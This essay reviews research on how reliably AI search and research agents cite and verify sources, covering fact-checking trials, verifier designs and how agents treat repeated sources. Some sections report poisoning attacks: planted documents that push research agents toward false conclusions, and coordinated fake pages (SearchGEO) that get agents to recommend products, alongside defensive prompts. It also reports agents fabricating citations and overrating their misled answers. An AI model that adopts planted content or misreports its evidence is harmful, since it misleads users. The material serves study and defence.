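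Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the method on 50 British analysts. A randomly chosen half had just been trained in the method and used it on the task, while the rest worked however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes. The researchers gave them the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, so the estimates could be compared with a correct answer. The group without the method was slightly more accurate, although the trained group was better at judging which information was useful. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work and found that the trained ones had not followed all the steps.

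The analysts averaged little more than a year's experience, and the puzzle supplied every number they needed, which real intelligence work never does. The trial also did not measure how often intelligence reports contain false statements, so it provides no figure to compare with an agent's. It does weaken one argument against agents. A search agent that never draws up a table of hypotheses departs from professional practice, but there is no good evidence that this makes its answers less accurate.

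## The view that agents cite sources without verifying them

Critics of search agents object that a link at the end of a sentence suggests the claim was checked, when the agent may only have run a search. They make four arguments: that attaching a citation does not verify a claim, that an agent can only find evidence somebody else has published, that no named person is accountable for its mistakes, and that people who rely on it lose the habit of checking. Better models should produce fewer bad citations, but they could also give people less reason to check.

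### A market-share table that failed when traced

When OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025, its product page showed a sample report on smartphones. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans traced one of the report's figures to its origin. According to the report's table, Apple's iOS had 69 per cent of the Japanese market and Google's Android had 31 per cent. The table cited Statcounter and Statista.

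Statcounter had not shown 69 per cent for more than a year. Evans had some trouble tracing Statista's number to the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, because Statista collects other people's data and tries to make visitors register or pay. Kantar's figures were 63 per cent Android and 36 per cent iOS, almost the reverse of the table's. Evans also found a Japanese regulator's survey of the phones people had, which put Android at about 53 per cent and iOS at 47.

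Evans asks separately whether the sources give that number and whether the sources are right. The table failed on both. Even an accurate copy of Statcounter's figure would have misled readers, because Statcounter measures web traffic and iPhone owners tend to use their phones more. Kantar's figures move by up to 20 percentage points from month to month, which is odd for phones that people keep for years. The request was also vague, since "adoption" could mean phones sold, phones in use or share of traffic, and an experienced analyst would have settled which one was meant before looking anything up.

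That example is out of date, because OpenAI has replaced the model behind the table several times. The programmer Simon Willison had spent two and a half years wanting an AI that could do search-based research, and by the spring of 2025 he was satisfied that it "actually works now". Developers can also add the missing check. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a bot that drafts corrections for posts on X, opens the page behind the link in each draft, extracts the text and has a language model check whether it supports the note. This check would probably have caught the 69 per cent figure, if the bot could get past Statista's registration page. It would not have caught the use of web traffic as a stand-in for phones, because a correctly copied Statcounter figure would have passed. One wrong number also can't establish how often agents still misquote the pages they cite, which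 would require measuring citation support across many reports.

When people said the models would improve, Evans replied that a table that is 91 per cent correct is no more use to him than one that is 85 per cent correct, because he still has to check every number and might as well do the work himself. Suppose a table has 20 numbers and the errors are independent. At 85 per cent accuracy, the chance that the whole table is right is about 4 per cent, and at 91 per cent it is still only 15 per cent. At 99.9 per cent it is 98 per cent, and most people would reasonably stop checking long before the models became perfect. Evans's argument would also count against medical papers, which doctors still read even though about one in six quotations in them is wrong in some way. Evans himself thinks an expert who can fix the mistakes could finish a 20-page report in a couple of hours instead of a couple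 of days. His objection is more serious for readers who don't know the subject and wouldn't think to ask what Statcounter measures.

### Evidence that nobody has published yet

An agent can trace a number to its original source only if someone has put that source online. Investigators also gather new evidence by calling a witness, requesting records or visiting an address. In the Stanford study, the fact-checker who exposed the Employment Policies Institute never left her desk, but she relied on a reporter who had visited its address. An agent could have retrieved the reporter's account as easily as she did, but it could not have visited the address itself.

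Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, ran into this limit while building a bot to write Community Notes about the American midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) explains that the bot watches for posts on which users have requested a note, looks for evidence and drafts a correction. Several models sort the requests, write the drafts and check one another's work, and she approves each note before it goes to human raters.

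A person can usually check simple election claims, such as when polls close, on an official website. The bot often can't, because state and local government sites frequently block automated visitors, as do social platforms. If a county official explains an incident on Facebook, a human can read the post, but the bot may have to wait for a local reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. It therefore relies on intermediaries for facts that officials may already have made public, contrary to the intelligence agencies' rule of citing the most original source. Products that follow websites' access restrictions can read fewer sources. In May 2025 Willison found that Anthropic's research tool appeared to obey robots.txt, the file that lists which pages a website asks automated visitors not to access.

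Fresh rumours are harder still, because there may not yet be a page that explains, say, a video of a ballot worker doing something that looks strange. Such rumours sometimes turn out to be true, as DiResta points out, so the bot can't safely assume that this one is false. Someone who knows the circumstances has to find out what happened, and on Election Day the officials who could do so are busy running the election. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, was in touch with local officials and had the staff to publish explanations on a Rumor Control website, where a bot could have retrieved them.

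The best reply is that fact-checkers also spend much of their time retrieving evidence. Mike Caulfield's agent used only published pages to show that the picture of Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez was fake. Websites also block agents for reasons of policy and money, which can change. DiResta's bot could read posts on X if she paid for access. A developer could let an agent email a county clerk or file a records request, although the agent would still depend on the clerk to reply.

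The Stanford Cyber Policy Center tested how well 15 models could match PolitiFact's ratings. Reasoning and web search did not bring the models close to the fact-checkers' verdicts, but supplying the fact-checkers' own summaries raised the score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The summaries nearly give away the verdict, so the increase is weak evidence that the models can judge hard cases, but better evidence that they can use finished human research far more reliably than they can find it.

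### Full Fact's test, before and after publication

For five months, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked AI models neutrally worded questions about the claims it was investigating, once before publishing each fact-check and once after. It tested Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Google's Gemini. Full Fact used APIs, the interfaces for programmers, so the answers may differ from those in the companies' own apps.

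Full Fact counted 39 major errors. ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook footage of a Unite the Kingdom march in September 2025 for footage of the one held in May 2026. Grok described a video of an Indian community event in Blackburn as a city council meeting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified it as a well-known viral recording of a parish council meeting from December 2020. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked in total, so the error rate can't be calculated.

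The timing of the errors is more useful. Full Fact lists six mistakes the models made after its articles appeared and more than three times as many from before. Some of the six were repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got the date of the march wrong, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. But most of the earlier mistakes do not reappear in the later list, as one would expect if the models depend on someone else investigating first. Other outlets may have covered the same claims in the meantime, so the improvement may not be due only to Full Fact's articles.

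Two days after Full Fact published its results, Huo (2026) reported better ones in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, wrote questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Some questions assumed the story was true, such as when NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. NewsGuard had already fact-checked these stories, which may partly explain why the chatbots did so much better than in Full Fact's test.

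Two other projects found that models handle well-known falsehoods better than details. For Full Fact's later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive civic topics, but some gave outdated information as current or presented one UK nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. In the United States, the Brennan Center found that AI systems disputed election conspiracy theories but often gave inaccurate answers about elections, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

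These tests matter because many people use chatbots as fact-checkers. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, X users sent Grok and Perplexity about 1.67 million fact-checking requests in English between February and September 2025. The tests are much weaker evidence about search agents. A chatbot often answers after a few searches or none, while an agent can open dozens of pages, trace a picture to an earlier post and revise its answer. Full Fact also used some models whose makers already had better ones. An agent built on a current model would probably have avoided many of the 39 errors, especially those about old footage that somebody had already identified. The before-and-after difference is more likely to carry over to agents, because if nobody has yet explained a video, a longer search may find only more copies of the false caption.

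Evidence from Community Notes is more relevant to agents, since bots such as DiResta's look for sources before they write. *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*, a June 2026 study by the Washington think tank R Street, favours the bots in its main finding. Raters complained most often that AI notes were unnecessary, which the study attributes to bots flagging posts that contain no factual claim. But raters' approval is a poor measure of a note's accuracy. DiResta describes a false claim that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed it, yet none of the notes submitted by humans and bots won enough support to appear.

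### Who answers for a mistake

According to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*, people write all of its own fact-checks, and at least two senior colleagues review each one. Someone who will have to explain an error to colleagues and readers has a reason to make one more phone call. Nico Dekens writes in *The slow collapse of critical thinking in OSINT due to AI* (2026) that a language model has "no sense of consequence". Dekens, formerly of the Dutch police, works in open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using publicly available material.

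A Community Notes bot called "Zesty Walnut Grackle", one of the programme's top contributors, wrote the false note about footage of the Boston protest, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The bot later corrected itself in public, but readers could not tell from its alias who was responsible. By October 2026 DiResta had learned that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme, so readers who know this can complain to the company.

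A person can easily put their name to a bot's work. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Alex Mahadevan publicly details what his note-writing bot does each day, on a page that supports the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation. A newsroom that publishes an agent's work can take responsibility for it as it would for an intern's.

Putting a person's name on a claim also does less to prevent errors than the critics suggest. American newspapers corrected few of the errors that their sources found, and courts still receive signed filings that contain AI-fabricated material. Accountability helps most when the responsible person can show the evidence for each statement, which is why some researchers want an audit trail for every claim.

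### What happens to the investigator's habits

Dekens's essay, first published in April 2025, is more about investigators than about software. He remembers analysts who would open a blurry photo in three tools, look for hidden data in the file and run five reverse image searches. Now, he writes, they paste the photo into an AI tool, read the suggested location and move on. He describes a plausible but hypothetical failure in which the tool places a protest near the Place de la République in Paris, and the analyst doesn't notice that the signs are Belgian.

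Dekens's main evidence is an early 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Dekens writes that trust in AI led to the drop in critical thinking, but a survey of this kind can't establish that. An easy task, for instance, may lead people both to trust the tool and to skip the checks.

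In a later month-long experiment, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*). In each session they discussed some items with a chatbot, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. They did 21 per cent better with the chatbot's help, but on the items they judged alone afterwards, they did 15.3 per cent worse in week 4 than at the start.

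This is a warning, but the participants' unaided accuracy before they talked to the chatbot did not change significantly. Losing a skill would probably have lowered that accuracy too, so they may only have been tired or briefly dependent after each conversation. Rani and colleagues had also removed the six items out of 55 that the chatbot got wrong in testing, which made it unusually trustworthy and gave participants little reason to keep checking it. Judging headlines is also very different from the work of a trained investigator.

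Trained investigators can also make mistakes while following their usual methods. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* mentions that major international newsrooms validated fabricated footage of Israel's strike on Evin Prison. Recognisable landmarks can make such a clip more convincing, so an analyst who matches the buildings to a real place may become more confident in a fake.

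Dekens uses AI every day and doesn't want his colleagues to give it up. He advises them to open the original material every time, work out a photo's location by hand before asking the AI, write their own summary before reading the machine's, and find at least one contradiction in its output before accepting it. This would keep an analyst in practice, but it would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, which was Evans's complaint about checking the smartphone table.

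## The view that verification must be built in as separate steps

Dekens's advice to check an AI's answers by hand works only while analysts follow it. Newsrooms rely less on willpower: the Associated Press requires approval for anonymous sources, and Full Fact has senior colleagues review a writer's work. These checks still apply when the writer is tired or too fond of the story.

People who hold the third view want to treat search agents the same way. Developers can train an agent to be careful, for example by rewarding it for handling conflicting evidence well, but a trained habit can fail on an unusual question. They can instead use ordinary software, which will run a check after every draft, whatever the question.

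Designs differ in how separate the check is. *DAGent* (2026) includes instructions for a research agent to stop before answering, go through a checklist it wrote at the start, and return to searching if the evidence for any item is weak. The instructions call this check "mandatory", but the model alone decides whether an item has passed. They also tell the agent to assume that an answer exists and never to give up, which is bad advice for checking a rumour. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) goes further and calls for a checker that is structurally separate from the writer, because a model that criticises its own text often confirms its mistaken premises.

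Microsoft already sells a deep research agent with a separate review step. A company blog post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes how one model drafts the report and a second reviews and improves it, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. On 100 research tasks, this agent scored higher than the single-model version by 2.58 points on factual accuracy, 3.04 on presentation, and 3.33 on breadth and depth. The second model therefore seems to have helped at least as much by editing as by checking facts. Microsoft ran the test itself and used another AI model to grade the reports.

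### A program that tests links

Some citations lead to pages that don't exist, and a program can detect this without interpreting the report. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, wrote one in 83 lines of code, called urlhealth. It requests the cited page and classifies the link as live if the page loads normally. If the site returns a "not found" error, urlhealth looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed but is now gone. If there is no copy, the model probably invented the address. The program classifies any other response, such as a block on automated visitors, as unknown.

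Three models answered 435 questions from an expert-written set, and could run urlhealth on their own links and correct them over several rounds. The share of dead links, including invented ones, fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's detailed breakdown differs slightly (it gives 2.4 per cent for GPT-5.1), but on either count the tool removed most of the dead links.

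The unknown links, which made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total, are a larger gap. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from an earlier run in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. At that rate, about 2 per cent of all GPT-5.1's links would be dead but classed as unknown, more than three times the 0.6 per cent that the tool confirmed as dead.

A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse with the same tool. It ran the check, then proposed the same bad links again, for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5 per cent of the links were not live, and 48 of the invented ones remained. Rao and colleagues conclude that a model needs competence with a tool as well as access to it. But the trial also let the model decide whether to act on the results of the check. A program could enforce the check even with a weak model, either by deleting every link that fails or by accepting only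 addresses that the agent has opened. Rao and colleagues suggest the second rule as a next step.

Stronger agents also fail to act on their checks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that carry out programming tasks. The agents tried to verify their work 99.5 per cent of the time, and the errors their checks reported were usually real. But the checks missed many other errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found.

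A working link is also a low standard. The urlhealth trial measured only whether pages loaded, so a model that replaced a dead link with a live but less relevant page would have improved its score.

### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

When several agents share the work, any of them can introduce a mistake. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They studied three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each one, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and a main agent puts together the final report.

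Their method starts with a sentence in the report that needs a citation but has none that supports it. It looks only at the material given to the agent that wrote the sentence. A language model then answers up to three questions: whether the material supports the sentence, whether the supporting passages had citations, and whether the agent carried those citations over. If all three answers are yes, the method repeats these checks on whichever agent supplied the passages, and continues back until it finds a fault or reaches the original web page.

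Over 20 research questions, the main agent was the source of 84.7 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6 per cent in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. The AI-Q figure is surprising, because its main agent made mistakes in only 31 per cent of the sentences sampled from its work, compared with 71 per cent for its researcher. One reason is that much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. The method of tracing errors may also contribute, because it works backwards and stops at the first fault. If the main agent drops a citation, the method attributes the error to it even if the researcher had already made up the claim. The 84.7 per cent figure therefore probably understates the researcher's part in the errors.

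The two systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31 per cent of AI-Q's final errors were statements that the agent's material didn't support, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. For TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95 per cent of errors were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic with a link to a source that didn't contain it.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q, separately. In one, the main agent received extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they added a sentence to its instructions telling it not to use information without citations. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that had a supporting one. It rose from 64.5 per cent to 69.7 with the extracts and 69.6 with the instruction, which left three in ten of those sentences without proper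 support. The overall quality of the reports stayed about the same. The gains were modest, and with only 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points, chance may account for some of them.

Neither fix adds a verifier. The first removes a round of summarising, which makes sense given where the errors were. MS-Agent's searchers, which summarise one page at a time, made mistakes in 0.9 per cent of sentences, while AI-Q's summaries of several pages together had mistakes in 62 per cent. Tracing helps developers see which step to change, though its labels matched those of human annotators on only 76 per cent of 50 test sentences.

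### Comparing rival leads before choosing one

A check on the finished report comes too late if the agent has spent all its searches on the wrong lead. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, examined failed runs on BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are hard to find online. In about 78 per cent of them, the agent had gone wrong early, while it was still choosing a direction, and its later searches tended to continue in that direction.

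Their system, HypoSearch, first has a model decide whether a question has one obvious next step or several plausible ones. If there are several, the model writes up to five hypotheses. For the *Vergara* lawsuit, these might be that a rich donor paid, a political group paid, or the lawyers worked for free. The program gives each hypothesis to a separate branch, which has a limited number of searches and no access to the other branches. Each branch returns the evidence for and against its hypothesis, the facts it has confirmed and the questions still open. A final agent compares the evidence instead of counting votes, then either answers the question or writes better hypotheses for another round.

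HypoSearch raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy on BC-small, a shortened BrowseComp, from 46.7 per cent to 60.0. Most of that gain came from making more attempts. When Zhou and colleagues ran the ordinary agent five times, taking the most common answer gave 56.7 per cent and the most confident one gave 58.3. The published scores fit a test of 60 questions, in which case HypoSearch got one more question right than the better of these methods.

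HypoSearch came first in all twelve combinations of three models and four tests, though by small margins. It needed about 29 per cent fewer tool calls with Qwen than five full runs did. With fewer hypotheses, it was less reliable and sometimes did worse than plain repetition.

This is close to how intelligence analysts test rival explanations, since both methods name the alternatives before evidence accumulates for one of them. Software may have an advantage, because HypoSearch's program starts every branch even if the model already favours one, whereas the British analysts who had trained in competing hypotheses did not follow all the steps. But one model writes all the hypotheses, so any explanation it omits gets no branch.

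### When the checker has the same blind spots

The main objection to built-in verification is that a checker that uses the same model as the writer may make the same mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, with no indication of which were its own. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, by a factor of between 2.3 and 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

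Asking the model to solve the problem again, without seeing its first answer, didn't help much. In 79 per cent of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. The exact figures probably don't apply to search agents, which can look things up, because they come from small models reading scans. But the figures are still a good reason to doubt a verification step that only tells the model to check again.

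Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same ability would almost always have been right. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found, using other data, that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones and that changing the model family or the prompt did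 not remove the shared errors.

Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found that the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Two judges from the same family therefore count as 1.3 independent votes under Kohli's formula, and two from different families count as 1.5.

Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping, because the errors that get past the first check are mostly ones the next will miss too. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this mathematically. For example, suppose a report has 100 errors, of which 80 are ordinary and 20 rest on a misunderstanding that all the checkers share. If each check catches nine in ten of the ordinary errors and none of the others, one check leaves 28 errors and a second leaves about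 21, but further checks can never bring the total below 20.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original writer. The records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete. More importantly, Song planted the errors, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

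### Giving the same model a different job

A checker can use the same model as the writer and still do a different job. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the checker can compare several drafts, focus on one claim, look up evidence the writer missed, and follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures. According to *PANINI-DR* (2026), several research agents have improved substantially by using a verifier's feedback.

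*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. Its verifier, DeepVerifier, summarises the agent's trajectory and compares it with a list of common failures compiled from 555 errors. It then writes narrow questions about the weak points, such as whether a source states a particular claim. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge uses them to score the original answer from 1 to 4.

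Wan and colleagues compared three ways of checking the same set of answers, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had produced them. The percentages they report correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones:

| Method | Wrong answers caught (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer without looking anything up | 6 | 0 |
| Send an agent to check the whole answer | 20 | 3 |
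| Look up answers to narrow questions | 30 | 10 |

Asking the narrow questions caught five times as many wrong answers as judging alone, with the same model, but it also raised more false alarms. A developer would need to decide how much unnecessary rework to accept.

Jin and colleagues found something similar with medical images. In their improved check, the model produces a rival answer and names a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original. A new session then looks for that detail without seeing either answer. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best alternative they tested. This method also tests rival explanations, and again a single model performs every step.

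A checker can also go wrong because it reads the same sources as the writer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted documents supporting false conclusions among the material that research agents could find. No agent reached those conclusions without the documents, but an average of 54.7 per cent of reports adopted them when one document was present. Five models had each identified every planted document as misleading when asked to check that document alone, so a lack of ability does not fully explain the agents' failure.

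Zhu and colleagues then added safeguards to one system, DeerFlow, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 76 per cent of reports, depending on the model. Instructions to corroborate important claims reduced this to 37 to 57 per cent, and a separate agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20 to 58 per cent. With both safeguards the range was 15 to 62 per cent, and the weakest model did worse than with either one alone. The checking agent used the same model as the writer and searched the same pool of documents, so it could find the planted document again and accept it. A checking agent that used another company's model might have done the same. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence as the agent collects it, and again when the agent writes its conclusions.

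### What a program can settle

Some checks need no language model, so they don't have its blind spots. Software can test whether a link opens, whether the agent visited the page during its run, and whether a quotation appears there word for word. Hirsch and colleagues used each run's logs to discard invented links. These checks take little computing power, so a research product has little reason to leave them to the agent's discretion.

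Checking whether a page supports a claim is harder to automate, because it depends on what both mean. A language model can make a useful first judgment but will sometimes be wrong. Checking whether the source is right can require knowledge that few people have. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that even PhD-level annotators were often slower and less accurate just outside their own specialism.

Most of the mechanical checks would miss the false documents that Zhu and colleagues planted. In their test, the agent could open a false paper, quote it accurately and cite it for what it said. Reports adopted the false conclusion 61 per cent of the time when the document looked like a research paper, and 37.5 per cent when it looked like a social media post. A fact-checker would check whether anyone outside the paper had heard of the institute that published it. A program can require that check, but someone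 still has to judge the results.

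## Can agents tell independent sources from repeated ones?

Zhu and colleagues misled their agents in more than half of the reports with only one planted document. Someone who wants a false claim believed can also publish it several times, and honest publishers unintentionally create similar repetition when they reprint one another. A careful reader should give the extra copies no weight, but must first recognize them as copies.

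### What a second source is worth

Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent probability of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A source then reports the claim, and it is four times as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. The report multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even and raises the probability to 50 per cent.

If a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4 and three independent sources each multiply the odds by 4, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. But if the second and third sources copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Only the first source then changes the odds, and the probability is 50 per cent. An agent that treats the copies as independent will put the probability at about 94 per cent instead of 50.

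Circular reporting produces this error on a large scale. For example, a spokesman makes a claim to a news agency, forty newspapers print the agency's story, an encyclopedia editor cites two of the newspapers, and a reporter takes the claim from the encyclopedia the following year. Every citation is genuine, but they all trace back to the spokesman.

Many sources are partly independent. Two reporters at one press conference heard the same official, but they may have asked different questions afterwards. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much such evidence should count in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using reports that are right 65 per cent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, as 1.27 if it is 0.6, and as one if they are pure copies.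 In the example above, evidence equivalent to 1.7 independent sources would raise the probability to about 73 per cent.

An agent can't tell from the wording of the reports which of these figures applies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves this for two identical reports. In the example, the right probability is 50 per cent if the second report is a copy and 80 per cent if its author reached the same conclusion independently. A program given only the two texts must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. To be right in both, it also needs information about where the reports came from.

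### How much of the news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the full collection and left out the matching article for many copies.

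They also labelled 150 of the pairs by why they matched. News agency stories accounted for 52, and newspapers with the same owner for 40. Another 22 were syndicated, eight came from press releases, one was a republished article, and 27 were false matches on shared text such as login pages. Many readers know to discount an agency story, but they are less likely to know that two local papers have the same owner.

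Search agents cite pages like these as if they were separate. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), Zhao, Hao and colleagues audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had already passed Tencent's check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2 per cent), the cited pages traced back to too few separate origins to count as independent support. The repetition did no harm here because the answers were right, but the same links under a wrong answer would have reassured a user just as much.

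Developers can train models to support their answers with independent sources. Zhao and colleagues built a small model that scores how well an answer uses its sources, then trained a model to write answers using that score as the only reward. On 512 questions, the share of answers with independent support for their main claim rose from 31 to 62 per cent. Much of this gain came from answers that had previously cited nothing valid. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share that failed on independence fell less, from 43 to 35 per cent. The writing model could not run new searches, and for some questions all the supporting pages it had traced back to the same original source.

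### Planted pages that agree

Repetition can also be deliberate. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test that inserts false recommendations into otherwise real search results. Thirteen models answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The planted pages succeeded if the agent's final answer recommended the product or service they promoted.

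The planted pages' overall success rate ranged from 0.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The test put these pages in every agent's first search results, so the rates apply to agents that have already come across such pages and would be far too high for ordinary searches. Averaged over the 13 models, a single authoritative-looking page succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time, several pages that appeared to agree independently 24.8 per cent, and pages that cited one another 37.2 per cent.

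The last result is the most worrying because the sources cited one another, so an agent could have followed the citations back to one origin without another search. However, these sets of pages also included an apparent authority, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted sources for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39 per cent with one source, 55 per cent with two apparently separate sources in agreement, and 77 per cent with three. Neither repeating a single source up to three times nor the pages' position in the results made much difference. The agent seems to have discounted plain repetition, as a fact-checker would, but treated each new website as an independent source.

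That credit is a mistake, because distinct sources are not necessarily independent. An agent can see from the results page that sources are distinct, meaning they have different names and addresses, but not whether they got their information separately. The planted sites were distinct, but one party was behind all of them, so the second and third should have added nothing. If that party has something to sell, even the first page should count for less than the fourfold increase in the example.

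The models that resisted the planted pages behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other results. The pages misled GPT-5.4-mini in only 0.8 per cent of cases. It made an average of 1.4 searches, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, 4.9 times on average, but the pages still misled it in 9.1 per cent of cases.

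Each kind of resistance has a weakness. In a smaller test about add-ons for AI agents, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed an invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. A model may know established password managers well enough to ignore a false one, but know little about a type of product newer than its training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the invented add-ons, but it was too suspicious. In 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages, it dismissed OpenClaw, a real agent platform, or its add-ons.

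A cautionary prompt helped somewhat. It instructed the agent to rank sources by quality, treat web content as potentially hostile, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The attack success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 for MiniMax M2.7. But the prompt could not specify which sources were independent, so three planted pages would seem to satisfy the requirement for independent sources.

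Asking the agent how good its answer is doesn't solve the problem either. On the consumer technology questions, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1, and had GPT-5.4-mini rate the same answers without knowing which ones the planted pages had affected. When an agent had resisted the planted pages, the two ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. When the pages had misled it, its own rating dropped much less than it should have, to 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the answer 0.30.

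### Repetition against a better source

An agent could partly protect itself by giving more weight to better sources, and many models already do. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave two tables with different values for one fact, such as an invented person's birth date, to 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They measured how naming the tables' sources changed the probability of each answer. The models typically preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

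This is a crude version of the letter grade that an intelligence analyst gives a source, but repetition overrode it. When two social media accounts each supplied the same table, every model preferred their version to the government's. The average shift was about 34 points, and it was still 30 points when one account supplied both copies. But when Schuster and colleagues listed both accounts above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to seeing the table twice, and hardly at all to how many accounts supplied it.

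An instruction to ignore simple repetition reduced its effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original order. Further training worked better. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, it cut the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79 per cent while keeping most of the model's preference for better sources.

These results seem to conflict with SearchGEO, where repeating one source had no effect. The most likely reason is that the tests used different models in different ways. The models Schuster and colleagues tested had to pick an answer immediately, without reasoning, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Chen and colleagues varied repetition for only one model, which could search again and write a full answer.

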